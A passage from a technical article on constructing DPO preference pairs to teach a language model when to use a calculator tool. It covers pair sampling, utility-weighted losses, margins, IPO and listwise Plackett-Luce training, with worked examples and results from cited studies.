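Dropping a sum that the model always solves without a tool is harmless, but a model that always calls the calculator is a problem. If its calls lead to the right answer 95% of the time, about two thirds of the prompts (0.95⁸ = 66%) yield eight TC responses and so no pairs. The remaining prompts yield only TC over TW pairs. The dataset has no NC over TC pairs, so training on it can't reduce the overuse it was meant to fix.

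A developer can avoid this by switching the tool off for some samples and forcing a call for others, while storing all of them under the normal prompt. A simulation by Han and colleagues partly supports this. They created a set of items with known rewards and a starting model that strongly favoured some of them. Drawing pairs uniformly from all items worked better than drawing them in proportion to the starting model's probabilities, which did poorly and barely improved with more labels.

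The opposite problem is that a few prompts supply most of the pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so doubling the samples for 235 × 48 to 16, in the same proportions, would raise its pairs from 21 to 84. Even when every prompt has eight samples, a prompt with seven NC responses and one incorrect response gives 7 pairs, a third as many as 235 × 48. Without a cap on pairs per prompt, questions of medium difficulty dominate the data.

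The limited evidence suggests that extra pairs from the same prompt add little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets. Training on 65 pairs, one per prompt, improved its best score by 0.28 points, while training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain and was unstable. These differences are tiny, and writing sonnets is very different from arithmetic. But *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, also found that adding repeated prompts with varied responses did not help DPO, and that diverse, unique prompts worked better. In the multi-turn agent work mentioned above, each task contributed at most five pairs, for a total of 161.

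An older remedy is to put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and divide the loss by their number. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human rankings of four to nine responses, after the reward model overfitted in a single pass over shuffled comparisons. The same arrangement works for DPO and saves computation, since the trainer evaluates each of the eight responses once instead of evaluating two responses for each of 21 pairs. Dividing the loss also makes every prompt count equally, as in the one-pair scheme, but with less noise.

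### Is it worth selecting pairs more cleverly?

Han and colleagues argue that it is, at least when labels are scarce. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best one after $n$ comparisons. Apart from constants, both bounds equal

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

$\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in which the parameters can move, $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its (pseudo-)inverse, and $I$ measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction. A scheme does badly if it rarely compares responses that differ in a way the model's behaviour depends on. In one test, the team used GPT-2 Large to sample eight film-review continuations for each of 175 prompts and kept one pair per prompt. Training on pairs chosen by their criterion gave a higher reward than training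 on arbitrary pairs, for the same drift from the starting model.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found little benefit from selection in a different setting. They trained newer models of up to 7 billion parameters on fresh samples drawn throughout training. One version picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The other picked pairs at random. Selection brought no consistent gain and made each cycle take about 20 times as long, but it protected the weakest model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses. With one judge, training on random pairs lowered that model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while training on selected pairs did not lower it.

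The two results are compatible because they involve different models, label budgets and selection rules. For category rankings, the case for clever selection is weak anyway, because the categories already determine the labels. Choosing the mix of pair types is probably a better use of time.

### Pairs made from other models' responses

Many tool-use datasets don't sample both responses from the model they train. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) builds one from four kinds of behaviour: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, and saying that the question can't be answered. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong and NC doesn't exist. An existing dataset supplies the questions for which a tool call is right, along with the correct calls. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, turned these questions into ones that need a follow-up or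 can't be answered, and wrote the remaining responses. The correct behaviour is the chosen response, and the rejected one comes uniformly at random from the three wrong behaviours.

The preference set built by Ross and colleagues has 4,500 questions for which a tool call is right, 3,000 that need a follow-up question and 3,000 that the model can't answer. Tool calls are the preferred response in 4,500 pairs and the rejected one in about 2,000, a third of the other 6,000. Direct answers are never preferred and are rejected in about 3,500. With 3,000 questions of each kind, tool calls would have been preferred in only 3,000 pairs and still rejected in about 2,000. Ross and colleagues gave tool calls the larger share to keep the model from becoming too reluctant to call tools. They also added an equal number of pairs in which a correct call is preferred to a corrupted one, which teach the model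 how to call a tool without affecting whether it calls one.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the results (in %) were:

| Training | When2Call score (F1) | Correct calls on a separate test | Declining when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use data | 31.9 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on When2Call | 49.4 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary data, then preference training | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

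Fine-tuning on the correct behaviours made the model too cautious about calling, and preference training avoided that. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but preference training recovered only part of the loss in correct calls, which fell from 57.9 to 51.7 with fine-tuning and reached 54.0 with preference training. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of rejected responses, because the preference data also had a different mix of questions and the added corrupted calls.

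*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, November 2026) is a dataset in which the chosen response is always a tool call. It takes these calls from about 1.5 million existing conversations with tools. Six small models, the smallest with 350 million parameters, produced responses at the same points in the conversations, and those that differed from the recorded calls became the rejected responses. After further filtering, 46.8% of the 9.65 million candidate pairs remained, or about 4.5 million.

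A rejected response in this dataset is thus one that disagrees with the reference, but it isn't necessarily wrong. In one pair, both calls request the price of Bitcoin, but one writes "usd" and the other "USD". The difference would matter only to a case-sensitive program. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected calls may be valid alternatives.

Every chosen response is a tool call, while many rejected ones contain no call (up to 75% for the smallest generator). Every pair that bears on whether to call a tool therefore favours calling. After training on subsets of at most 50,000 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model handled one set of realistic tool requests slightly better, averaging 77.6% against 76.5% before. But its score for recognising that no available tool fits fell from 76.0% to between 65.8% and 69.2%. Training on an older dataset with the same procedure left that score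 at 75.0% to 77.9%. A dataset filled with pairs that rank NC above TC would presumably have the opposite effect.

Some datasets always take the winner from the same source. *FinTrace* (2026) pairs a reference solution to a financial task with the trained model's own attempt, and keeps the pair only if a judge model prefers the reference. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies a simpler rule, which chooses the larger model's response over the smaller model's. Such rules risk teaching the model to copy the winner's style, and a developer with a correctness checker doesn't need them. If a developer uses responses from a stronger model, it seems safer to let them appear in every category, so that their style doesn't predict which response wins.

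### How good should the two responses be?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They used a reward model to grade five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. The results below are for their larger dataset, which has 41,633 prompts. The chat score is the length-corrected score from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The arithmetic score is accuracy on GSM8K.

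| Chosen | Rejected | Chat score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the chosen response largely determines the result. Replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered the chat score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered it by only 2.9. In a further test, using better chosen responses with a similar quality gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while keeping the same chosen responses and widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4. They also cite earlier work in which pairing the best response with the worst did about as well as pairing it with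 a random other response.

On arithmetic, however, both effects are around one point, so the chosen response doesn't clearly matter more there. None of the tests measured tool use. In a category ranking, the rejected response determines what the pair teaches. NC over TC teaches the model to skip the calculator, while NC over NW teaches it to calculate correctly. A developer who used only NC responses as chosen because of the chat result would remove every pair that favours the calculator.

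Pan, Cai and colleagues also show that when the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained supplies the rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In practice, DPO scored 37.6 on chat and fine-tuning scored 35.8. Training on datasets in which a reference solution always wins may therefore do little more than make the model imitate that solution. But mixing in 10% of pairs with the model's own rejected responses raised the chat score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8 to only 27.7 when they were poor.

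### Why similar pairs can make both responses less likely

DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies attribute this mainly to pairs of similar responses, and some report that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning.

The reason lies in the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

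$$\Delta \log \pi_w \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \propto g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

When the responses are similar, the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose $g_w$ has length 3, $g_l$ has length 5, and their inner product is 12. The chosen log-probability changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and the rejected one by 12 − 25 = −13. The margin still grows by 10, so the loss falls.

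*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis, taken from earlier work, to pairs meant to shorten a model's reasoning, where the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one. Across 1,000 pairs tracked during DPO training, both responses became less likely in 75.4% of pairs and more likely in 21.2%. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4%.

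Those pairs were probably an extreme case, but some pairs in the calculator example look similar. Response 6 follows the same working as a correct answer until it drops a carry, and response 8 differs from response 4 mainly in two swapped digits. NC over TC should be safer because the two responses differ as soon as one calls the calculator. Length may also matter, since the gradient sums over tokens and so tends to be larger for a longer response. In a pair of TC over NW, the chosen response is a short call and the rejected one is a long calculation, the combination that Pan, Yu and colleagues studied.

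The best-supported remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen response:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The step then follows $(1+k)\,g_w - g_l$, where $k = \lambda/(\beta\,\sigma(-m))$. In the example above, the chosen response's probability rises when $k$ exceeds 1/3. Pan, Yu and colleagues tested the term on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with pairs that favoured the shortest correct answer. Plain DPO lowered accuracy on the MATH500 test set from 92.4% to 90.4%, and adding the term raised it to 92.8% with shorter answers. On the AIME 2024 math competition, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.3% with plain DPO and was 55.8% with the term, but these differences amount to about one problem out of 30. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the chosen response's probability fell little with such a term, but the study included no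 run without it.

Other remedies have less support or solve only part of the problem. Dividing log-probabilities by length, as SimPO does, still left 85.6% of the tracked pairs moving in the same direction. *ACPO* (2026) treats the two responses asymmetrically and reports that this preserves the chosen response's reward in models that process images and text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes replacing the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss.

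A developer can also filter the pairs by length. *ChainPrune* uses a correct answer as the rejected response only if it has at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens as the chosen one. The LLM-jp-4 team instead dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than a factor of 1.5, to stop the model from learning length instead of quality. The second rule suits tool use better in principle, since length isn't one of the criteria. But a calculator call is often much shorter than written working, so the rule could remove most pairs of NC over TC.

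The fine-tuning term also affects the middle category, because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response in each pair. On its own, it would pull the rate of calculator use towards the calculator's share of the chosen responses. With all cross-category pairs, that share is 6 of 21 for 235 × 48, 9 of 21 for the harder sum and 2 of 17 for the easier one. The term therefore still favours the calculator more on hard sums than on easy ones, but it also keeps the model making some calculator calls on sums it can do without help.

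## What trade-off between correctness and cost do the pairs teach?

A category ranking orders outcomes, but a model has to decide whether to call the calculator before it knows the outcome. For a given question, let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer without the tool and $q$ the chance with it. Under Xu and colleagues' utility function, the model should call the tool when the expected gain exceeds the tool cost:

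$$q - p > \alpha.$$

Zeng and colleagues derive a more general version, which they call the tool-invocation condition. A call is justified when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than its extra cost times $\lambda/R$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost and $R$ is the reward for a correct answer. If training ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero, and any gain, however small, justifies a call.

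Ranking TC above NW only restricts $\alpha$ to between 0 and 1. Suppose the calculator is always right and the model gets a sum right 60% of the time without it. Calling it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.4, so the model should call it if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and answer unaided if $\alpha$ is 0.6. The preference pairs are the same in both cases, but training on them will push the model toward either calling or answering unaided. The pairs therefore imply a tool cost, even if the developer never chose one.

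### The tool cost implied by equal pairs

To find that cost, draw one tool-free response and one tool response to the same question, and compare them under the three-category ranking. The tool-free response wins whenever it is correct, which has chance $p$. The tool response wins when it is correct and the other is wrong, which has chance $q(1-p)$. If both are wrong, there is no pair. At the first training step every pair counts equally, so the net push towards answering unaided is proportional to

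$$p - q(1-p) = p - q + pq.$$

The expected-utility rule would give $p - q + \alpha$. Equally weighted pairs replace the tool cost $\alpha$ with $pq$, the chance that both responses are correct, because NC over TC counts as a full win even though the two differ only in the tool call.

The push favours the tool only when $p$ is below $q/(1+q)$. At that threshold the gain from calling is

$$q - \frac{q}{1+q} = \frac{q^2}{1+q},$$

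which is the implied tool cost. Under the four-category ranking, the tool-free response also wins when both are wrong. The threshold then becomes $1 - 1/(2q)$, and the implied cost is $q - 1 + 1/(2q)$.

| Tool's accuracy q | Three categories: tool favoured if p is below | Implied cost | Four categories: tool favoured if p is below | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
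| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.11 | never | at least 0.40 |

Under the three-category ranking, the implied cost of a tool call falls as the tool gets less reliable, although a call costs the same whether or not it works. The implied cost is steadier under the four-category ranking when the tool is right more than half the time. But when the tool is right only 40% of the time, the four-category ranking trains the model to guess even on questions it can never answer unaided, because NW beats TW more often than TC beats NW.

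These costs can be far from what a developer would choose. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the calculator led to a right answer 99% of the time, which implies a cost of 0.49, but they chose 0.2. The stronger reasoning model was right 96% of the time, which implies a cost of 0.47, but they chose 0.6. Equal pairs would make their model use the calculator too little and the stronger reasoning model too much.

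More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the order of the outcomes doesn't contain the missing number. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove more generally in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which response won can always select the most preferred of the models it could produce. Training has to trade some prompts off against others, and the wins alone don't show which prompts matter more. In one DPO run, they found that 27% of 100 held-out comparisons had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

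### Weighting each pair by its utility gap

A developer who is willing to state $\alpha$ can put it into the training loss. The simplest way is to use the four-category ranking and multiply the loss on each pair by the difference in utility between the two responses. For one tool-free and one tool response, the possible pairs are:

| Tool-free response | Tool response | Chance | Winner | Weight |
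|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | TC | pq | tool-free | α |
| NC | TW | p(1 − q) | tool-free | 1 + α |
| NW | TC | (1 − p)q | tool | 1 − α |
| NW | TW | (1 − p)(1 − q) | tool-free | α |

Adding the weighted chances of a tool-free win and subtracting that of a tool win gives

$$\alpha pq + (1+\alpha)p(1-q) + \alpha(1-p)(1-q) - (1-\alpha)(1-p)q = \alpha + p - q.$$

This is negative, and so favours the tool, exactly when $q-p$ exceeds $\alpha$. The result follows because each weight is a difference in utility, and the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

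The same repair works for the three-category ranking if the tool penalty applies only to correct answers, as in Zeng and colleagues' reward. The weights are then $\alpha$ for NC over TC, 1 for NC over TW and $1-\alpha$ for TC over NW. The net push is $p-(1-\alpha)q$, so the tool is favoured when $q-p$ exceeds $\alpha q$.

The three sums from the pair-drawing example show how much the weights matter. In the table, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of correct answers among the eight samples, and a positive push favours answering unaided. The equal pairs use the three-category ranking, and the weighted pairs use the four-category ranking.

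| Sum | p | q | Equal pairs | Weighted, α = 0.2 | Weighted, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 × 48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.13 | +0.53 |
| 4,837 × 962 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| 15 × 12 | 0.83 | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.03 | +0.43 |

For 15 × 12, equally weighted pairs push strongly against using the calculator. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the pairs favor neither option by much, because one in six answers without the calculator was wrong. For 235 × 48, the weighted pairs push against the calculator only because one of the three calculator calls contained a typing error. At the calculator's usual accuracy of 99%, the weighted push would be −0.19, which favors using it.

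The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The category labels are correct.
- The samples give fair estimates of $p$ and $q$. They don't if the model starts by hand and calls the calculator only when it gets stuck, because the tool-free samples are then the ones that went well.
- Every tool response has the same effect on the decision to call, and so does every tool-free response. A long written calculation contributes many more tokens to the gradient than a short call, and some of that may spill over onto the decision.
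- Each question contributes the average over its pairs. A plain sum keeps the right direction for each question, but gives more weight to those with many pairs.

The result also applies only at the start of training, when every pair has the factor $\sigma(0)=1/2$. For the perfect calculator with $p$ = 0.6 and $\alpha$ = 0.2, NC over TC has a total weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and TC over NW has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so training correctly favours the calculator at first. But the margin of TC over NW will probably grow faster, because its weight per pair is four times as large and pairs of NC over NW also push NW down. Suppose the margins reach 0.5 for NC over TC and 2 for TC over NW. The factors are then 0.38 and 0.12, which gives a push of about 0.045 against the calculator and 0.038 in favour, so from then on training discourages a call that the expected-utility rule recommends.

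This reversal requires a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model can control only whether it calls the tool, every comparison between a tool-free and a tool response has the same margin. Training then settles where that margin equals the log of the ratio of the tool-free side's total weight to the tool side's, here log(0.12/0.32) = −0.98. Weighting therefore corrects the margin's sign, but the margin is much larger in magnitude than the utility difference of −0.2.

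### Margins and offsets

Another way to express how much better one category is than another is to subtract a required gap $\Delta$ inside the loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta).$$

Meta used this form for the reward model of its Llama 2 chat models. Raters marked each preference on a four-point scale with "significantly better" at the top, and Meta set a larger $\Delta$ for clearer preferences (*Llama 2*, 2023). This made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses differed more.

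Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) applied the idea to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They set $\Delta$ to a constant times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores, so a constant of zero gives ordinary DPO. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by the reward achieved and the drift from the starting model. Among the runs that no other run beat on both measures, the share that used an offset was 100% with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000.

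For tool use, the natural offsets are the utility gaps, $\alpha$ for NC over TC, $1-\alpha$ for TC over NW, and so on, but they don't correct the balance at the start of training. A pair's initial factor becomes $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.55 for an offset of 0.2 and 0.69 for 0.8. With the perfect calculator and $p$ = 0.6, the push against calling is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and the push for it is 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28, so the net push is still against calling. Multiplying both offsets by the same constant doesn't fix this, because the ratio of the two factors never rises above about 1.42, and it would have to exceed 1.5 for the push for calling to be larger.

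An offset matters more later in training, since a pair keeps at least half its full push until its margin reaches $\Delta$. The push continues past that point, so the offset acts as a soft minimum for the margin and sets no upper limit.

### Why the margin keeps growing

Because NC is preferred to TC in every pair, no finite margin $m$ minimises the DPO loss. Once $m$ is large, the size of the gradient is about $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Raising the margin by one more unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total. Subtracting an offset or multiplying by a weight doesn't create a minimum.

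Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one pair for each comparison: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. The categories NC, TC and incorrect have the same structure. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO converged to always choosing $a$, however strong they made the regularisation.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the direction of the update converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin, provided that some change of parameters can rank every pair correctly and the model behaves approximately linearly around its starting point. Only the pairs at that smallest margin determine the final direction. In experiments with 1,000 pairs on GPT-2 models, the 10% of pairs with the most accumulated weight held about 11% of the total early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 passes.

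Utility weights would lose their effect in that limit. At large margins, a pair with weight $w$ has a loss of about $we^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$, the same as an unweighted pair with margin $m-\log w$. The fixed offset $\log w$ becomes negligible as the margins grow. This suggests that utility weights suit short training runs.

### What limits the growth

In practice the main limit is that training stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this with a tolerance $\tau$: a pair stops changing the model once its slope, measured against the log-probability gap, falls below $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-m)=\tau$ gives a final margin of

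$$m = \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

The gap in log-probabilities is $m/\beta$. It is zero when $\beta$ is at most $2\tau$, is largest near $\beta = 4.6\tau$, and declines as $\beta$ increases further. In Kruzhilov's experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, the final drift from the starting model was 0.83 per token at $\beta$ = 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, and the model hardly changed at the smallest values of $\beta$. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model learn more from the pairs can therefore make it learn less.

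With utility weights, $\beta$ becomes $w\beta$ in this formula. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006. For $\beta$ = 0.1, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 then give final margins of 3.5 and 4.9, so a 4-to-1 ratio in utility becomes a 1.4-to-1 ratio in margin.

The older two-stage method has some protection against this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite even when one response always wins. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. A fixed amount of label smoothing restores a finite optimum. If the loss treats each label as correct with probability 0.9, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, for every kind of pair.

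IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the implicit reward it is, up to a constant factor,

$$L = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The push reverses once a margin exceeds 1/2, and $\beta$ again controls how far the model moves. In the three-action example, strong regularisation kept IPO close to equal probabilities. IPO still controls only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that each response's own probability can drift far from its starting value, so both can still become less likely.

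IPO also implies a tool cost of its own. The target of 1/2 can't hold for all three kinds of pair, because if NC leads TC by 1/2 and TC leads incorrect by 1/2, NC leads incorrect by 1. With $a$ NC, $b$ TC and $c$ incorrect responses and all cross-category pairs, the best compromise puts NC ahead of TC by $(a+b)/2n$ and TC ahead of incorrect by $(b+c)/2n$, where $n=a+b+c$. The first gap as a share of the total corresponds to $\alpha$:

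$$\alpha_{\text{implied}} = \frac{a+b}{a+2b+c}.$$

This is 0.50 for 235 × 48, 0.45 for the harder sum, and 0.70 for the easier one. IPO stops the margins from growing, but the mix of samples still determines how heavily a tool call is penalized.

### Using the utility gap as the target

The obvious next step is to replace IPO's fixed target with the utility gap:

$$L = \big(m - [U(y_w) - U(y_l)]\big)^2.$$

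Whitfill and Slocum use this loss with gaps that people supplied. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. On held-out pairs, the squared error between the implicit reward gaps and the stated amounts was 56% lower after training on such amounts than after ordinary DPO. With a category ranking, $\alpha$ determines every gap, so no annotator is needed.

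The targets are now compatible, because an implicit reward equal to the utility plus a constant meets them all. The loss also leads to the right choice when the model can control only whether it calls the tool. A squared loss is smallest when the margin equals the average target, with targets counted as positive when the tool-free response wins and negative when it loses. That average is $\alpha+p-q$, so the expected-utility rule holds at the end of training as well as at the start.

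A model that can fit individual training responses may still memorize that 235 × 48 is 11,280 without learning when to call a calculator on a new problem. Training on many different questions, with few passes over the data, should help.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to use such gaps, including DPO with an offset, a squared loss, and ordinary DPO with an added squared term. The paper proves that accurate gaps can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, and that moderate errors in the gaps don't remove this benefit. In general chat tests with three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, DPO with an offset had the best average win rate, DPO with the squared term came second, and the squared loss alone did less well. That ranking may not carry over to tool use, where the size of the gap decides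 whether a call is worthwhile.

### The result depends on which alternatives were sampled

Even with unlimited data, DPO can produce different rankings from the same preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO orders responses by their Borda count, the chance that a response beats a random alternative from the dataset. This order matches people's scores if everyone shares the same scores and the Bradley-Terry model holds. If people's scores differ, the order can depend on which alternatives the dataset contains.

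In their example, half of the annotators score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score. If the first two responses are equally common in the samples, DPO prefers the second when the third makes up 2% of the samples, but prefers the first when the third makes up 4%.

The same thing can happen with a single developer and a fixed ranking, because preferences then vary with luck instead of with the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls anything that affects preferences but is missing from the data "hidden context". When a model decides whether to call a tool, the hidden context is whether the answer will be right.

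Suppose the model can answer unaided (right 60% of the time), use a perfect calculator, or abstain, and the ranking from best to worst is NC, TC, abstain, incorrect. The unaided answer beats each alternative 60% of the time, and the calculator always beats abstaining. If unaided and calculator responses are equally common in the data, their Borda counts are equal when abstentions make up 20% of the samples. DPO favours answering unaided below that share and using the calculator above it. Adding "I don't know" responses can therefore change how often the model uses its calculator, even though the ranking, the model's accuracy and the cost of a call are unchanged.

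IPO has the same weakness. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs consistent preferences for which the choice of samples can put the best response anywhere but last. It also proves that sampling can't reverse the order when preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking. Individual responses under a category ranking meet that condition, so sampling changes only the gaps between them, as with the implied costs of 0.45 to 0.70. The decision between answering, calling the calculator and abstaining doesn't meet the condition, because the unaided answer beats abstaining less reliably than the calculator does.

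In the example, the squared loss with utility gaps avoids this dependence. At $\alpha$ = 0.2, the average gap between answering unaided and using the calculator is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, however many abstentions the dataset contains. The developer must also give abstention a utility, and here any value between 0 and 0.8 fits the ranking.

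## How does a listwise loss use the whole ranking at once?

DPO and similar methods compare two responses at a time. A listwise loss takes all the ranked responses to a prompt and measures how probable their order is under the current implicit rewards. The usual model for this is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best response from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left.

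At each choice, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these chances:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent process, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each item's score and then sorts the items by the noisy scores. The other responses on the list therefore don't affect how two responses compare. The chance that response 1 ranks above response 4 is $\sigma$ of their score difference, with or without response 6 on the list.

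To get a DPO loss from this, replace each score with the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Every term in the numerator and the denominator then contains the same factor $e^{\beta \log Z(x)}$, so it cancels within each choice, as it does within a pair. Writing $u_k$ for the implicit reward of the response in position $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{list}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j} - u_k\Big].$$

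Rafailov and colleagues derived this version in an appendix but ran their experiments on pairs. In PyTorch it takes two lines:

```python
def listwise_dpo_loss(u):   # implicit rewards, best response first
    tail = torch.logcumsumexp(u.flip(0), dim=0).flip(0)
    return (tail - u)[:-1].sum()
```

Suppose training has given implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to responses 1 (NC), 4 (TC) and 6 (NW) from the calculator example. The chance of picking response 1 from all three is 2.72/(2.72 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.506. The chance of then picking response 4 over response 6 is 1.65/(1.65 + 1) = 0.622. Multiplying the two gives the ranking a probability of 0.315 and therefore a loss of 1.15.

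The three pair losses are 0.47 for NC over TC, 0.47 for TC over the incorrect response and 0.31 for NC over the incorrect response. They total 1.26, which corresponds to a probability of 0.283, lower than 0.315. Adding pair losses treats the comparisons as independent, so some probability goes to circular results that no ranking can produce, such as NC beating TC, TC beating the incorrect response and the incorrect response beating NC. With these rewards, circular results in the two directions together take up 21% of the probability.

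### What happens to the middle category

The gradient of the listwise loss pushes the log-probability of the response in position $k$ by

$$\beta\,\Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(k)\Big),$$

where $p_j(k)$ is that response's chance of being picked at choice $j$. (For the last response, count a final choice with chance 1.) At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, and the pushes, leaving out $\beta$, are:

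| Response | Plackett-Luce | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NC | +2/3 | +1 |
| TC | +1/6 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −5/6 | −1 |

TC loses the first choice, which has three candidates, and this pushes it down by 1/3. It wins the second choice, which has two, and this pushes it up by 1/2. With pairs, both comparisons have two candidates, so the two pushes cancel. Losing to NC pushes TC down less in a list because the downward push is split between TC and the wrong answer.

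With the same ranking, the listwise loss therefore implies a smaller penalty for tool use than training on all pairs does. In the list above, the wrong answer made no tool call, so the pushes on the two tool-free responses add up to −1/6 and the calculator response gets +1/6. With all pairs, both totals would be zero.

The effect is larger with eight responses. The table below shows the total push on responses that call the calculator, for the three sums from the pair-drawing example. Responses within a category are in random order because Plackett-Luce requires a full ranking.

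| Sum | All cross-category pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 235 × 48 | −2.5 | −0.40 |
| 4,837 × 962 | +1.5 | +1.05 |
| 15 × 12 | −4.0 | −0.94 |

Both losses push the model away from the calculator on the easy sum and toward it on the difficult one, but in different proportions. With pairs, the push away is 2.7 times as strong as the push toward. With the listwise loss, the two are about equal. A model that couldn't tell the two sums apart would therefore learn to call the calculator less often from the pairs, but very slightly more often from the lists.

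The listwise loss also acts mostly on the bottom of the list. With eight distinct positions, it pushes the best response by +0.88 and the worst by −1.72, while a loss over all pairs pushes them by +3.5 and −3.5.

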